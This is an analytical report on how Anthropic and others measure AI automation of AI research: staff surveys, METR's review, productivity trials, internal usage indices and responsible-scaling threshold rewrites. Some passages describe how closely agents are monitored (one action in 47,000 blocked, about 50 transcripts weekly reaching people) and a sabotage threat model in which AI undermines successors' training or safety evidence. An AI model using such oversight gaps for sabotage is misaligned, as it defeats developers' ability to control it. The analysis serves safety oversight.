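The survey's framing may have pushed answers towards "unlikely". Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents at the top that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 was the level of safeguards above the one Anthropic was using, so respondents knew that a "yes" could mean stricter requirements for their employer. The key question appeared in a table about the capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it reasonable to tell staff the survey's purpose, but thought this wording could lead them to understate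 what the model could do.

METR rated the framing, the one-sided follow-up and the small sample as minor issues. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. Still, people might find it harder to defend a worrying answer to a colleague than to give one in a survey.

Another minor issue was that Anthropic asked staff about "modest" improvements to scaffolding but left out "modest" when it described the result in its risk report. This made the result sound stronger than it was, because some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools.

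### METR's verdict and proposed fixes

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the risk report had been its only evidence. Anthropic had privately shared some further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but still not enough.

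METR agreed because of its own test results and because, months after the release, there were no credible reports that anyone had used Opus 4.6 to automate a dangerous field of research. Part of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. A developer has to judge whether a model is safe to release before seeing what the public does with it, so METR's agreement does little to support using the survey for such decisions.

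METR proposed several fixes:

- Let respondents enter any percentage, or add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)".
- Survey more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.
- Use neutral wording instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule something out.

The first and third would take almost no effort. A larger sample is also feasible in principle. METR itself surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work between February and April 2026. A laboratory might struggle to find 349 people who know an unreleased model well, but it could find more than 16.

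METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood in April and one that allowed for two changes it expected Anthropic to make, disclosing the missing answer and restoring the word "modest". These changes would make the risk report's description of the survey accurate, but both versions kept METR's objections to the answer options, the framing and the sample. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it or ask for anything to be removed. METR hopes to avoid such veto rights in future.

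### The surveys before and after

Anthropic had run a similar survey for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it ran another for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| What Anthropic asked | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | Could it be a drop-in L4 within three months? | Is it a drop-in L4 now, or could it be within three months? |
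| Answers before any follow-up | None said it had crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 2 said already, 3 said likely, 11 said unlikely | 1 said already, 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Reported gain in productivity | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% | About fourfold |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding agent most. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and kept notes. Anthropic widened the group for Opus 4.6 because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people who use a model less are less able to judge it.

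Between these two surveys, Anthropic also dropped a useful safeguard, which was to decide in advance what result would rule out the threshold. For Opus 4.5, fewer than half of the respondents had to believe that the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and the median productivity gain had to be below threefold. The median was 100%, or twofold, so the model passed, but it would have failed if the rule had used the mean, which was 3.2-fold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no such rule and said only that it would expect many positive answers, across most or all areas, for a model that had reached the threshold.

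Under the Opus 4.5 rule, Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold for Opus 4.6 without contacting anyone, since five of 16 is less than half. That rule was permissive. If seven of 16 experienced researchers thought a model could do a junior colleague's whole job, most people would not conclude that it was safely below the threshold. A rule fixed in advance is still better than none, because a developer that sees the answers first can always find reasons to discount the inconvenient ones.

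Five of the 18 respondents (28%) thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement or had a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. The share was close to the 31% for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. Anthropic did not contact the respondents afterwards, although it suspected that a clarifying conversation would again have lowered the numbers.

The samples are too small, and the questions too different, to show whether opinion had changed. But one would expect stable answers if staff compared each model with the junior job as it was at the time, since that job keeps shifting towards the work AI does badly. Anthropic's question did not specify a year, so two respondents could have had different versions of the job in mind.

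Anthropic called the results "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in L4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this was the wrong question. His wording was garbled, but a commenter took him to mean that Anthropic should have asked whether the results were inconsistent with the model being a drop-in L4, and that they did not seem to be. This is a good objection, because to rule out a claim, a developer needs evidence that would be surprising if the claim were true. A split of opinion among 18 people would not be very surprising if the model could do some junior jobs and not others.

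By then the threshold in Anthropic's rewritten policy concerned its whole research staff rather than an entry-level employee, and the survey had become a minor part of the evidence. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported no survey about replacing an L4. Anthropic relied on its experience of using the model, including examples of failures from everyday work, and on measures of the pace of progress.

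### Reported productivity and the pace of research

Respondents also estimated how much more productive the models made them. For Opus 4.6, the estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. With a range that wide, the average depends heavily on who is in the sample. The differences may be real, because someone who writes new code all day can hand over more to AI than someone who maintains fragile infrastructure. Respondents may also have interpreted "productive" differently, for example as writing more code or as finishing more projects.

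For Mythos Preview, Anthropic took the fourfold figure seriously but did not think research was progressing four times as fast, since experiments also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain of about 40-fold in individual productivity. If each percentage gain in productivity always has the same proportional effect on progress, a fourfold gain would make progress only about 30% faster.

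This all assumes that the fourfold figure is accurate. Staff can count the hours they worked last week, but to estimate a productivity gain they have to guess how that week would have gone without AI. METR doubted the survey largely because an experiment had shown how wrong people can be about this.

### Experienced developers who thought they were faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

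The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, and most recorded their screens. They had defined the tasks before the coin toss, so they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several small ones, a problem in studies that count finished tasks or lines of code.

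Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers took 119 minutes with AI and believed they had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff had made an error of the same size about Opus 4.6, their median gain would have been about 34% instead of 100%. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error from different people with much better tools, but an error this large would change how one reads the survey.

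The slowdown is a dated result, from early-2025 tools and people who knew their code so well that AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result did not show that AI was unhelpful elsewhere, or that later models would not speed up the same people. The gap between belief and measurement is more relevant to Anthropic's surveys, because a better model does not make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without it.

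The programmers thought AI was more useful than it was, so this evidence does not show that Anthropic's staff were too quick to answer "unlikely". If the staff shared that bias, they would have overstated how close Opus 4.6 was to replacing an L4, and the case for ruling out the threshold would be stronger than the survey suggested. The framing of the questionnaire biased answers in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The trial also tested estimates of time saved, not judgements about whether AI could do a whole job.

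### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

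METR considers these estimates unreliable because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed admitted holding back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, so the data left out a tenfold saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work by hand.

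Task times also became harder to measure, because programmers who set an agent to work on one task often did something else while they waited and could not easily say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026 and that its own estimates of the speed-up are probably too low, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of the size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, and about 20% overall under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

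These figures are far below the doubling that the typical Anthropic respondent reported, but they do not refute it. Anthropic's staff were using a newer model than most of the trial covered, and the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. As AI becomes more useful, controlled trials become more important but also harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Developers may then have to rely more on staff reports, even though trials are the best way to check them.

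### What staff can judge that tests cannot

A survey can still cover parts of the job that no task-based test has captured. Staff who work with junior researchers know whether those researchers ask for help at the right time, tell others when a plan has changed and notice when a project no longer matters. The staff can weigh these abilities against a model's speed at coding and judge whether the model would be an acceptable colleague.

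Respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey reported that the model sometimes completed week-long L4 tasks in less than a day with some human hand-holding. An automated test would usually forbid such help or fix the amount. Staff can tell whether a person made two quick corrections or made the hardest decisions in the project, and the person has effectively kept the job only in the second case.

Staff's descriptions of what the models lacked may be more useful than their yes-or-no answers. They said Opus 4.5 did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a person's understanding of the overall goal. For Opus 4.6, the main weaknesses they reported were managing a week of ambiguous work and understanding the organisation's priorities when making trade-offs. They also said it lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions, had difficulty revising plans and tended to miss side effects that the code's tests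 did not cover. For Mythos Preview, they again listed week-long ambiguous tasks, priorities and taste as weaknesses, and added checking its own work, following instructions and weighing evidence.

One weakness of these lists is that Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 survey respondents what an L4 could do that the model could not, and people asked for shortcomings will usually find some, however good the model is. But the complaints are specific, recur from one model to the next, and resemble the poor research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found when outside reviewers assessed AI-written papers. They also describe things staff have seen a model do, so staff don't have to imagine working without AI.

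A developer could build on this by asking staff about recent events. Staff could report how many of last month's projects the model took from a vague request to a result they trusted, and how often they stepped in, instead of estimating the chance that it could replace an L4. METR remains optimistic that careful questions, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could produce useful evidence. Managers of L4 staff would be especially good people to ask, since they already decide what to delegate to a junior researcher and how closely to check the work.

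## Records of how AI is used inside the laboratories

In staff surveys, people guess how their work would have gone without AI. Laboratories also keep records that don't depend on memory, such as who wrote each piece of code, how long an AI agent ran and how often a person had to step in. Anthropic and OpenAI published several figures based on such records in 2026. These figures describe partial automation much better than a yes-or-no question about replacing a junior colleague, but none is a count of jobs, and each is easy to misread.

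### How much code Claude writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May, up from low single digits in early 2025. Merged code has been added to the company's shared codebase, so the figure leaves out drafts that engineers threw away.

The share of code written by AI doesn't show how much work people have handed over to it. Suppose a laboratory's engineers used to write 100,000 lines a month. If they still do, and Claude adds 400,000 more, Claude's share is 80% although nobody has handed over anything. If the total stays at 100,000 and the engineers now write only 20,000, Claude's share is again 80%, but they have handed over four-fifths of their programming. Telling these cases apart requires the total amount of code as well as the share.

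Lines of code are also a poor measure of difficulty. Anthropic describes how its employees' work changes with experience. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Work at every level can produce code, but the person who worked out why the network was slow may have changed only ten lines. Claude could therefore write most of the code while people still made nearly all the difficult decisions.

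The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If so, a further rise in Claude's share of the code would add little to the company's output unless review also became faster.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which it called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most here:

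- AL0: AI is not involved.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works without people, from identifying a problem to deploying the solution.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (collaboration) or above, so Claude must have collaborated on at least 64%. Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the R&D areas measured.

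Full autonomy (AL5) is a higher standard than most jobs require, so its absence doesn't show that Claude couldn't yet replace anyone. A junior researcher doesn't usually choose the problem, solve it and deploy the result alone. AL4 is much closer to how a junior researcher works with a manager. If Claude reached AL4 on everything an entry-level researcher does, Anthropic might have little reason to fill the post, and the index would still show no full autonomy.

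The 26% is a share of work, so Claude might lead about a quarter of everyone's tasks, or nearly all the tasks in a quarter of the jobs. It would be close to a threshold like AI R&D-4 only in the second case. A breakdown by job would show which is true, and Anthropic presumably has the records to produce one.

The index shares a weakness with the code figure, because it rises when AI adds work as well as when AI takes work over from people. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, probably including some work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people lead 100 tasks and AI leads 35 additional ones, AI's share is 35/135, or 26%, even though people lead as many tasks as before.

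Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them because people could hardly have read so much material. But a message saying that Claude has finished an analysis may not mention that someone spent an afternoon correcting it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

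The rise since February is too large for a few misjudged tasks to explain. The level is much less certain, because much of the work falls just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads". If slightly more generous raters had moved a fifth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the headline figure would have been about 39%. Anthropic could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

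The September figures also show roughly how closely people watch the agents. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000, or one to two in every 1,000, and passes about 50 to people. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one to two million by this route, although whoever assigned the task may also read the result. The amount of work that agents do with so little human review may matter more for the risk of sabotage than whether anyone's job has disappeared.

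### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

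The AI versions of an intern, an entry-level researcher and a mid-career engineer are not ranked from lowest to highest the way the human jobs are in an ordinary company. OpenAI's intern has to be able to do a certain kind of task, which someone else may define and direct, so partial automation is enough. Many human interns could not do a task that takes a skilled researcher several days. AI R&D-4 required a model to do the whole of an entry-level researcher's job, including work nobody had defined. OpenAI's High threshold depends on the total benefit to its researchers, so a system that OpenAI calls an intern could be worth more to them than a mid-career engineer if each researcher could run ten copies.

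The most widely quoted figure from the announcement is that the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for each day a person worked, about the same as one agent running day and night for every member of staff. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

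Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for every day of human work. But the figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that spends eight hours repeating the same mistake still adds a full workday to the count. If a better model did the same work in half the time, the number of agent-workdays would halve even though the agents had become more useful.

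Use of AI also varied widely around the average. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts nearly everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so AI was doing some of the work in many different roles.

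### What OpenAI's agents do, and how often people step in

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's classification of six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring have grown notably since then. High-level planning still made up a very small share of the output.

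OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, which probably makes planning look less important than it is. A program may take 50,000 tokens, while advice to abandon a project may take one sentence and add almost nothing to planning's share, even if a researcher follows it. The figure is good evidence that agents mostly build and run things, but weaker evidence that they have little influence on what people choose to do.

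Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, researchers have not moved their questions to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over this task from several teams without replacing anyone on them. A threshold based on one complete job would not detect this change, even if agents took over a dozen other tasks in the same way.

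OpenAI had another AI system classify agent sessions by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several task lengths. But more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

That figure can support opposite conclusions. A reminder to use the right dataset is counted the same way as an idea that rescued the project. Nearly half of the successful tasks needed no intervention, which is a lot of unassisted work if researchers assign thousands of tasks. But these tasks are much shorter than the few-day tasks in OpenAI's definition of an intern, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

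The rising success rates are also an imperfect measure of model improvement. OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and these are probably clearer than average. Researchers also choose what to delegate. Success rates will rise without any improvement in the model if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and may stay flat while the model improves if they start delegating harder tasks. Giving each new model the same sample of old tasks would avoid this, but the agents would then be working outside the live projects that make these records valuable.

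### Busier laboratories and faster progress

A laboratory can write more code and run more agents without making discoveries any faster. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but it notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. It expects progress to speed up by less than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

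The best evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and to interviews with staff.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that the pace had about doubled, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier 1.7, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

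METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If this estimate is right, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace (80% of 0.9). Yet Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants and that fully autonomous work contributed less, though there were signs that this would soon change.

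If METR is right, the pace of progress has nearly doubled at a company where people still direct the research, and partial automation accounts for most of the increase. METR had accused Anthropic in May of overlooking this situation. It is also the clearest case so far of a pace-based threshold and a role-based one leading to different results. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

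Gains in individual productivity can also differ greatly from gains in the pace of research. In informal Slack polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

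A twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be roughly right. The calculation that converted the spring survey's fourfold gain into 30% faster progress would convert a twelvefold gain into about 60% faster progress, close to the 70% or so due to AI in METR's figures. The agreement may be a coincidence, since all of these numbers are rough, but it shows how a large gain for individuals could become a moderate one for the laboratory.

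METR's result could still be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at the rest of research. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused, since nobody could observe Anthropic without AI. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it seems unlikely that their expectations biased the result towards finding one.

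Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the most important question, which is how much of the acceleration came from AI.

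### Whether laboratories still hire junior researchers

Hiring seems to be a more direct test of a role-based threshold, since laboratories would probably hire fewer junior researchers if AI could do their job. But economists have had to ask laboratories for headcounts by seniority, and outside estimates from sites such as LinkedIn are only rough. Public evidence therefore can't establish whether the leading laboratories are replacing junior researchers with AI.

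Even complete hiring records would not establish whether AI could do a junior researcher's job. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a laboratory might hire more junior researchers as AI took over more of their work. It might also stop hiring them because it had run short of money, changed its strategy or found the labour market too competitive.

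Headcount might also stay the same even if AI greatly increased the amount of work a company does. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people still control the direction of the work, but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A company could reach that point by giving its existing 100 employees more and more AI agents. The change would not appear in its staff records, because AI would be doing the work of at least 9,900 people the company had never employed.

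Hiring would also give a late warning, because a laboratory has reason to keep recruiting junior researchers as long as they do something that AI cannot. The mix of hires would be more informative than the total. If a laboratory hired fewer junior researchers but more senior ones, and spent more on running agents, AI would be a likely explanation, since a shortage of money would probably reduce all three.

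### Measures that could show automation across many roles

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its effects. Six of them bear most directly on partial automation:

| Measure | Sign of more automation | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | More time directing and checking AI | A change in company priorities; thinking away from the computer |
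| Headcount, seniority and spread of performance | Fewer staff, or a wider gap between them | Funding, the labour market, strategy |
| Computing power by use | More for AI working inside the company | More efficient models; pressure to serve customers |
| Capital share of R&D spending | More on computing relative to everything else | Larger training runs; changes in chip prices |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt its recommendations with little change | Staff playing down AI's role to protect their reputations |
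| List of what AI may do without approval | AI may take important actions alone | Practice that differs from the written rules |

Records of how researchers spend their time are the most promising of these for finding automation that a role-based threshold misses, because they would cover every role and could show automation even if AI couldn't do the whole of any job. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, for instance as writing code, interpreting results or reviewing an agent's work. A laboratory could then see whether research engineers, managers and senior scientists were all handing over parts of their jobs at once. Employees might reasonably object to being monitored so closely, although publishing only averages would help.

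However, the share of time that staff spend supervising AI is hard to interpret, because it can rise or fall as AI does more of the work. In the earlier example of a job that took 100 hours a month, AI left a person with 20 hours of their own work and 10 of supervision, so supervision took a third of their time. If a better model halves their own work, the share rises to half. If a later model leaves only 5 hours of their own work and 2 of supervision, the share falls to 29%, even though the job now needs only 7 human hours. A developer that saw this fall might conclude that staff were using AI less, when AI had taken over most of the supervision.

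The laboratory would therefore also have to record how many human hours a typical project takes. In the example this number falls from 100 to 30, then 20, then 7, so it always moves in the right direction. The projects measured would have to be comparable over time, which is difficult in research, but a laboratory could repeat a few standard ones, such as adding a dataset and testing its effect.

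Computing records would be a useful check because companies already keep them in detail. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing the computing power a company uses for its own AI agents with the amount it uses to serve customers. If both double, the company may simply be growing. If only internal use grows, its staff are probably giving AI more of the work. This comparison would cover every role, but it would not show whether the agents accomplished anything.

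The capital share is easier to calculate but less informative. A laboratory that spends $100 million on staff and $300 million on computing has a capital share of 75%. If it trains a larger model and its computing bill rises to $900 million, the share rises to 90% even though the laboratory has automated nothing. Separating the cost of running agents from other computing costs would help. OpenAI's median researcher was using about $150,000 worth of AI a year at customer prices, assuming 250 working days, which is comparable to a professional salary.

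A developer more worried about sabotage than speed should look first at permissions and major decisions. An agent that is allowed to start a large training run without approval has an important part of a senior employee's authority, even if it couldn't do a junior employee's job. Time records and headcount would not show that the agent has this authority.

Even a good set of measures could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human task, such as setting the direction of research, might barely change the measured share of automation and still speed up progress dramatically. Most of the measures also record automation that has already happened, so a developer that waited for them to look alarming could have little time to respond.

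Companies would collect most of this data themselves, and they might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The METR assessment is an early indication of how far such access may go. Globaia notes that Anthropic planned a check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research, but dropped it before METR had reached any conclusions on that question.

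## How the thresholds were judged and rewritten

Before most of these records existed, Anthropic had to decide whether its models could replace a junior researcher. In November 2025 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, and in February 2026 it concluded the same of Claude Opus 4.6.

By February, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy page that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. This mattered because the policy then in force put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

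Anthropic had already prepared for this when it launched Opus 4.5, by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. These reports seem meant to serve much of the purpose of the affirmative case, the document on misalignment risks that AI R&D-4 required. They were a sensible precaution because they made a wrong answer about the threshold less harmful. But an affirmative case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and the policy set no such standard for the voluntary reports.

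### Version 3.0 drops the junior researcher

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy has a single threshold for automated R&D, which does not refer to entry-level researchers. Anthropic would consider it met when a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic had earlier used the same test for AI R&D-5. In effect, Anthropic merged its two AI R&D thresholds by deleting the lower one.

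In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the thresholds would create more agreement about AI risks. If a model clearly crossed one, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic's example was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

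Anthropic also cited slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards on its own. The research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The announcement doesn't explain why the reference to an entry-level researcher in particular was removed. But the complaint about ambiguity fits AI R&D-4 well, since neither the automated tests nor the staff survey had clearly shown whether Opus 4.6 met that threshold.

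Another argument for the rewrite, which Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a threshold, because a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a weak reason for deleting AI R&D-4. That threshold required ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the main extra work would have been writing the affirmative case. This also makes it less likely that Anthropic deleted the threshold to save money.

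### What Anthropic promised instead

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the automated R&D threshold, its own plans include:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems;
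- systematic assessments of whether Claude's goals and behaviour are what Anthropic intended;
- an internal team or system that finds more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding them;
- published Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Its security would have to withstand most state attackers. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

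The affirmative case remains only in these recommendations, although the Risk Reports may cover some of the same material. The new policy also dropped the language implying that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post about the reasons for the rewrite, concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself, though Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

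Williams and Freund think the loss of this commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry about it less than other critics do, because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor did not match them. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they came to see it more positively. They think admitting the constraints is better than leaving promises in place that a company would break under pressure.

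### A separate threshold for sabotage

AI R&D-4 was mainly about sabotage, and version 3.0 moved that concern to a separate threshold. The new threshold applies to AI systems that a developer relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expected the threshold to apply first to systems used inside major AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

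This definition suits the danger better than one based on a job, because it depends on access and trust. An Anthropic model could reach the sabotage threshold before AI R&D-4, and the company would not have to determine whether the model could do everything a new employee does.

Anthropic's new threshold for sabotage applies earlier than the old one, but its requirement is less firm. Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, but offers no guarantee.

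### What doubling means

Readers soon pointed out that the phrase about two years of progress in one could refer either to the growth of AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, clarified that it meant capabilities overall.

If Anthropic had meant productivity, its staff's survey answers would have put it at the threshold before it published version 3.0. On the capabilities reading, Anthropic estimated that individual productivity would have to rise about 40-fold to reach it.

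The policy gives an example in which, in a normal year, computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain, though twice as large as a 9-fold gain, equals only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

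In this example, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace of progress overall. AI researchers can improve algorithms quickly, but they can't make chip factories deliver sooner. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

Version 3.1 also added another way to meet the threshold. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This brought back a role-based threshold, but for the entire research staff. If those staff cost $400 million a year, models that could replace them for up to $2 billion a year would meet the threshold.

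Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from the progress made between 2018 and 2024 to the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research. Anthropic said on its policy page that the revision did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. The changelog is more accurate, because people could look up the old baseline but have to estimate the new one.

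### Why steady progress does not count

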